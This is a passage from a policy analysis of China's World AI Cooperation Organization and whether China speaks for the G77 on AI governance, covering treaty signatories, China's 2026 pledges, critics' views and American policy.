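The low threshold lets WAICO start without waiting for dozens of parliaments, but it also means that China and two other countries could make up the whole Council at first. The treaty leaves many decisions to the Council, including its rules of procedure, the financial regulations, the scale of contributions and the approval of new members. Any two of the three countries could decide all of these by vote. Magliveras worries that WAICO would then be little more than a bilateral arrangement, and this concern holds even with the corrected arithmetic.

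Countries that ratified later could reopen these decisions if they had the votes. But rules tend to be harder to change once a secretariat has hired staff and drawn up budgets under them, so a signatory that cares about how WAICO works has good reason to ratify early.

### What China promised in 2026

At the July conference Xi made several pledges on behalf of China. They are separate from the treaty, so WAICO's members have no right to them and countries outside it may benefit. According to Caixin Global, over the next five years China will:

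- provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries;
- set up centres for cooperation on using AI with six regional or political groupings, including the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab League and BRICS;
- deploy Mazu, an AI system that gives early warning of dangerous weather, in 30 countries.

These promises are easier to check than most of the 2024 action plan. A thousand training places a year would also be a large increase on the three workshops that Fu Cong counted in May 2026, which had brought in nearly 200 people in total. But if China divided the places evenly among the other 133 members of the G77, each would get about 38 over the five years, or seven or eight a year. Their value would also depend on what counts as a place, since a master's degree would help a country short of engineers more than a week of lectures would.

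The weather system may be the most immediately useful of the three, because a flood warning can save lives even in a country with no AI industry. It will need local weather data and a reliable way to reach people in danger. The regional centres are harder to judge without budgets or opening dates. The G77 is not among the six groupings, so this part of the offer does not go through the Group, even where its members could benefit.

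None of the pledges specifies an amount of computing power. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, whose country had signed the treaty the day before, asked the conference for broader access to computing power and advanced models for developing countries. The same day, China's economic planning agency and other departments issued a separate plan for international AI cooperation, covering eight areas and including better access to computing power, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Guterres told the conference that the UN would soon propose a global fund for AI development, which could pay for some of what Hun Manet wanted if governments contributed.

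At the BRICS summit in September 2026, Xi also proposed an open-source community to cooperate on large language models, applications and technical training, according to CKGSB Knowledge's *China’s AI push to the Global South*. The Action Plan already included open-source software, which is also one of WAICO's functions. Making the proposal at BRICS gave China a way to offer open-source cooperation to India, a BRICS member that is not among the 37 named signatories of the WAICO treaty.

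## Whether China speaks for the Global South on AI

Uruguay, as chair, formally speaks for the G77 in 2026. China could speak for developing countries in a looser sense if it asked for what they want and they followed its lead. The Group's statements show what its members have agreed to ask for, and the list of WAICO signatories shows how many have followed China into its new organisation. It is harder to judge whether China's interests as a supplier of AI fit those of the countries that would buy it.

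### The case for China

At a conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping said China had founded WAICO "to answer the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua. This was a fairly modest claim to have listened to developing countries rather than to represent them. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership at the same conference and thought WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping AI, but Kazakhstan is not a G77 member.

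António Guterres gave WAICO some UN goodwill when he called it a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative. But he was describing the organisation's origins, and he went on to say that a handful of countries could not govern AI and that every nation needed a seat at the table.

African supporters give more practical reasons. In ITEdgeNews' *TICON Africa Backs Global AI Cooperation Body*, the technology organisation TICON Africa says that African countries could help shape AI standards instead of relying only on those written elsewhere. The Lesotho Tribune expected Lesotho to gain technical cooperation, skills and a role in international AI policy. A small country with few diplomats and hardly any AI industry has little chance of getting these on its own.

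Some also share China's view that development should come first. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, told the Shanghai conference that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning" (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). He argued that countries first had to be able to take part in the AI economy.

The shortage behind these arguments is real. Africa has about 260 data centres, compared with more than 4,400 in the United States, according to Cai and Guan (2026) in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai.

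### The doubts

Critics disagree about China's aims. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, gives one of the more pessimistic readings in *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from the Slovak think tank CEIAS. Caster argues that when China defends sovereignty over technology, it is defending state control of information, unconstrained by international human rights law. He says WAICO could make this approach seem normal by training officials and setting technical standards, and its members could then promote it in more influential forums. This is a forecast, as WAICO has not yet trained anyone, and Caster accepts that China's bid for leadership is so far "more aspirational than impactful".

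Two months before the treaty was signed, Basu (2026) predicted in *China's Pivot on Global AI* that China would use WAICO to build agreement among its members and then coordinate their positions at the UN. The G77 would be an obvious place to try this. If WAICO's members arrived with agreed wording, a sizeable minority of the Group would already support it, though the rest would still have to consent. This coordination can't have happened yet, because WAICO's Council does not exist.

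Basu also wrote that developing countries had neither explicitly endorsed China's AI diplomacy nor backed its new institutions. The claim about institutions has been out of date since the July signings. The claim about endorsement holds up better because, as Basu points out, many of these governments also see value in human rights safeguards and want to keep working with the United States and Europe.

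Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, doubts that WAICO is mainly about rules. On present evidence, Blablová sees it as a "container" for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. It would give China more partners, a standing group of supporters at the UN and more outlets for Chinese AI. If that is right, Caster's fears may be overdone, and countries that expect something new from WAICO may be disappointed.

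Basu Chandola of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, calls China's approach "selective shaping". In *China’s WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order* (India's World, 2026), Chandola argues that China is concentrating on areas where it has an advantage, such as technical standards and training, and is not trying to redesign all of AI governance. This fits well with China's handling of the 2024 UN resolution, where it dropped its more contentious demands and kept the parts about capacity-building.

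*Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026), an Australian commentary in The Strategist, warns developing countries not to be "fooled" by Xi, but their governments may know what China wants and still find the offer useful. The article also compares WAICO with the treaty on weapons in space that China and Russia proposed in 2008, which attracted few supporters. The comparison seems weak, because WAICO already has dozens of signatories and requires much less of them than an arms treaty would.

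### What the Group asked for in 2026

The Group made statements about the UN's Global Dialogue on AI in January, May and July 2026. The table sets its positions beside China's.

| Subject | The Group in 2026 | China |
|---|---|---|
| Main forum | The UN, the "most legitimate and inclusive forum" | The UN as "main channel", with WAICO outside it |
| Who decides | Governments, with respect for sovereignty and policy space | Governments, with respect for sovereignty and national differences |
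| Capacity-building | Lasting support for universities, regulators and research centres | Mostly courses so far, with offers of laboratories and infrastructure |
| Money | Predictable finance, including voluntary funding options from the UN | Training places and technology, with no overall budget |
| Limits on technology flows | Governments should examine them carefully | Opposed, especially to American export controls |
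| Risks | Bias, surveillance and manipulation, among others | Misuse and loss of human control, among others |

China's position overlaps heavily with the Group of 77's. In January the group wanted the Global Dialogue to keep a "strong intergovernmental foundation", and it repeated the point in May. According to Caster, China also prefers talks between governments to forums where companies and campaigners have a say too. However, developing countries have their own reasons to prefer such talks. Each has a vote in the General Assembly, and few have technology companies or lobbyists to represent them elsewhere.

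None of the three statements uses the phrase "human rights", and neither does China's 2023 initiative. But in May the Group asked for risk analysis based on UNESCO's principles, which cover human rights, and it referred to law or international law in all three statements. Its language on human rights is still closer to China's than to Europe's.

The differences are easier to see in the May statement, in which the Group of 77 worried about the misuse of AI for surveillance and said that voluntary approaches alone could not deal with systemic risks. It named no country, but Basu notes that China has exported facial recognition systems through its Digital Silk Road programme. The Group also called any approach that "sidelines multilateral processes" unacceptable. That could apply to a Western club, or to WAICO if it ever competed with the UN.

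China benefits from how the Group assigns responsibility. In January the Group asked for technology transfer "in particular from developed to developing countries", and in May it complained that control of AI lay in a few hands, "mainly from the North". Neither statement applies much to China, which calls itself a developing country. Yet Cai and Guan note that the United States and China together produce most leading models. Their figures for private AI investment in 2025, $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, partly support the Group's wording, but they exclude state funding.

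At the Global Dialogue in July, the Group of 77 made four requests:

- to make capacity-building a permanent part of international cooperation, going beyond "isolated training activities";
- to put voluntary funding for it into practice;
- to use the Dialogue to match countries with partners and expertise;
- to make the UN's various AI bodies work together better.

It thanked UN agencies for their help and mentioned the 2024 General Assembly resolutions without saying who had led them. It did not mention WAICO, the 2023 initiative or the Group of Friends, and neither did the January and May statements.

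This silence is only weak evidence against the idea that the Group looks to China to lead on AI. The July statement came more than a week before the WAICO treaty was signed, although the proposal was a year old by then. The Group works by consensus, so a member such as India could have kept out any praise for a Chinese project. Uruguay was also speaking for "the Group of 77 and China", so China accepted the sentence calling the UN the most legitimate forum, and it would be wrong to read that sentence as a rebuke to Beijing.

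### Which members signed the treaty

Of the 37 countries on the fullest list of WAICO signatories, 29 are G77 members other than China. Seven are outside the Group: Belarus, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Serbia and Uzbekistan. The 29 make up about 22% of the Group's 133 members excluding China.

Two uncertainties about the signatories barely affect this total. The unnamed 38th signatory would bring the share to just under 23% if it belonged to the Group. ITEdgeNews lists the Democratic Republic of Congo where other lists have the Republic of the Congo, but both countries are on the Convention on Biological Diversity's copy of the G77 membership list, so the count is the same either way.

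Support varies a good deal by region.

| Countries | Signed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| G77 members, excluding China | 29 | 133 | 22% |
| Africa | 13 | 54 | 24% |
| Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) | 7 | 11 | 64% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5 | 33 | 15% |

Southeast Asia is the only one of these regions where most countries have signed. No Pacific island state has signed, which suggests that need is not the main reason for joining, since the poorest and smallest countries would then have been the keenest. Closeness to China may better explain who has joined, though the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand have so far stayed out.

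Cai and Guan help to explain why developing countries have not moved together. They sort them into four types by what they can do with AI and what they want from its governance:

- most African Union members put development first;
- ASEAN tries to balance outside rules against its own needs;
- India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are strong enough to seek rules of their own;
- Pacific and Caribbean states rely heavily on templates from UNESCO and regional organisations.

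Brazil was the only one of the four countries in the third type to sign. Cai and Guan conclude that the Global South is unlikely to become a "third pole" in AI governance soon, and expect looser cooperation on particular problems, such as the cost of computing power or data in local languages. They wrote this for a forum at the Shanghai conference, so hostility towards China is unlikely to explain their conclusion. If they are right, no single country could speak for all these governments on AI.

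Cai and Guan are also wary of counting signatures because, they argue, it is easy to get developing countries to sign and much harder to give them the means to test models, regulate what they buy and obtain computing power. The later signings suggest that signing can involve little. Brunei and Togo sent ministers, but the other six countries signed through their embassies in China, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

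### Why absence is not opposition

A government may be absent from the list because it objects to WAICO, is still reviewing the treaty or has not yet had a senior official take up the matter. Thailand is not on the list but is friendly, and its prime minister spoke at the Shanghai conference. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *รอง นรม. และ รมว.กต. ได้ร่วมคณะผู้แทนไทย นำโดย นรม. ร่วมพิธีเปิดการประชุมปัญญาประดิษฐ์โลก ค.ศ. 2026* (2026), Thai officials called the event important because it would help WAICO produce concrete results.

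Uganda and Iraq, early sponsors of China's 2024 resolution, are not on the list either, and neither is Uruguay. Uruguay may have preferred not to take sides while speaking for the whole Group, but that is a guess.

India's absence matters most, given its size and AI ambitions. Vajiram & Ravi's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) notes that India is the only founding member of BRICS that has not signed. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an Indian opinion article, called this a "peculiar position" for a country due to host the BRICS summit that September.

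A year earlier, Indian officials had told reporters that India could support a statement welcoming cooperation on AI, including China's proposed organisation, without joining the organisation, according to Outlook Business' *India Signals Cautious Backing for China's Global AI Body*. One official said India could press for international norms from outside. India then sent a mid-level delegation to the 2026 conference in Shanghai. According to India's World, India decided not to join because of worries about Chinese influence over critical technology and because of the state of relations between the two countries.

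India also has a rival project. Its AI Impact Summit in February 2026 produced the New Delhi Declaration, which 91 countries and international organisations had joined by 24 February, according to Lokmat Times' *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (2026) describes how the Indian government used the summit to promote "middle powers" as a third path. The declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), calls for "multistakeholder engagement", meaning a role for companies and civil society as well as governments.

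That total is more than twice WAICO's, but the two are not really comparable, because a declaration creates no organisation or fees and China endorsed this one too. Countries can also sign declarations they have doubts about. CircleID's *AI*, a commentary on the summit, says Brazil signed the declaration despite President Lula's reservations. Five months later Brazil also signed the WAICO treaty, which looks more like keeping its options open than choosing a leader.

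### China as a supplier

China's interests and those of poorer countries overlap most on price. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and adapt. Indian companies already use these models to cut costs. India's World reports that customers of OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models, used Chinese models 78% more than American ones in the last week of June 2026, though that is only one marketplace. An open model also gives a country part of the technology transfer that the Group has been asking for, without requiring it to join WAICO.

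The economist Alicia García Herrero, also writing for CEIAS, argues that China wants open models to become the world's default and take business from American companies. The weakness of this strategy is that nobody can charge much for something anyone can download, and Chinese AI companies make very little profit. Users benefit while the strategy lasts. If the companies stopped releasing new models, countries could keep the ones they had but would gradually fall behind.

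Dependence on Chinese technology is a harder problem. The Group said in May that developing countries "must not remain mere consumers" of AI, but Chinese companies gain when other countries build their systems on Chinese models and equipment. Blablová expects Chinese standards to spread this way more than through official documents. Basu warns that a Chinese language model, wherever it is used, might censor discussion of subjects such as the right to protest. Engineers can retrain an open model to remove some of this censorship, but many G77 members don't have enough engineers who can do it.

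Sameer Patil of the Observer Research Foundation worries that a foreign supplier, Chinese or American, could cut off access overnight. The risk is greater for chips and online services than for a model a country has already downloaded. Cai and Guan suggest adding clauses to cooperation agreements to stop suppliers from locking customers in, which would protect the "policy space" the Group has repeatedly asked for.

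None of this is unique to China. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan told the New Delhi summit that the United States wanted the world to use American AI "from the bottom up", including its chips. But the conflict between seller and customer is more awkward for China, because China claims to be answering the Global South's call and the United States does not. China could ease the financial side of this conflict by paying into the global AI fund that Guterres plans to propose, which would be closer to what the Group has requested than another course in Shanghai.

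### The American opening

The United States has made China's task easier. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports that Michael Kratsios, another White House adviser, said at the same summit that the country "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The United States still endorsed the summit's declaration, which relies on voluntary and non-binding frameworks. Two years earlier, it had led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. Basu reports that the Trump administration has since cut the State Department's cyber diplomacy staff and left two international groups that worked on digital rights and training.

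China therefore has less competition at the UN for the support of developing countries, and even a modest programme of workshops stands out. American policy has also been hard to predict. In June 2026 the Commerce Department briefly restricted foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models, then lifted the controls once new safeguards were in place. Blablová thinks such changes could make China look like the steadier partner.

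The United States is still competing for customers. *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* reports that Kratsios announced an AI programme within the Peace Corps, the American volunteer service, and new World Bank funding to help countries buy AI systems. A government that wants a health service chatbot could accept both the American and Chinese offers.

The American rejection of the UN's role in AI governance may also make the Group and China look closer than they are. Both defend that role, so they have had little reason to argue in public about how much of it WAICO should take on.
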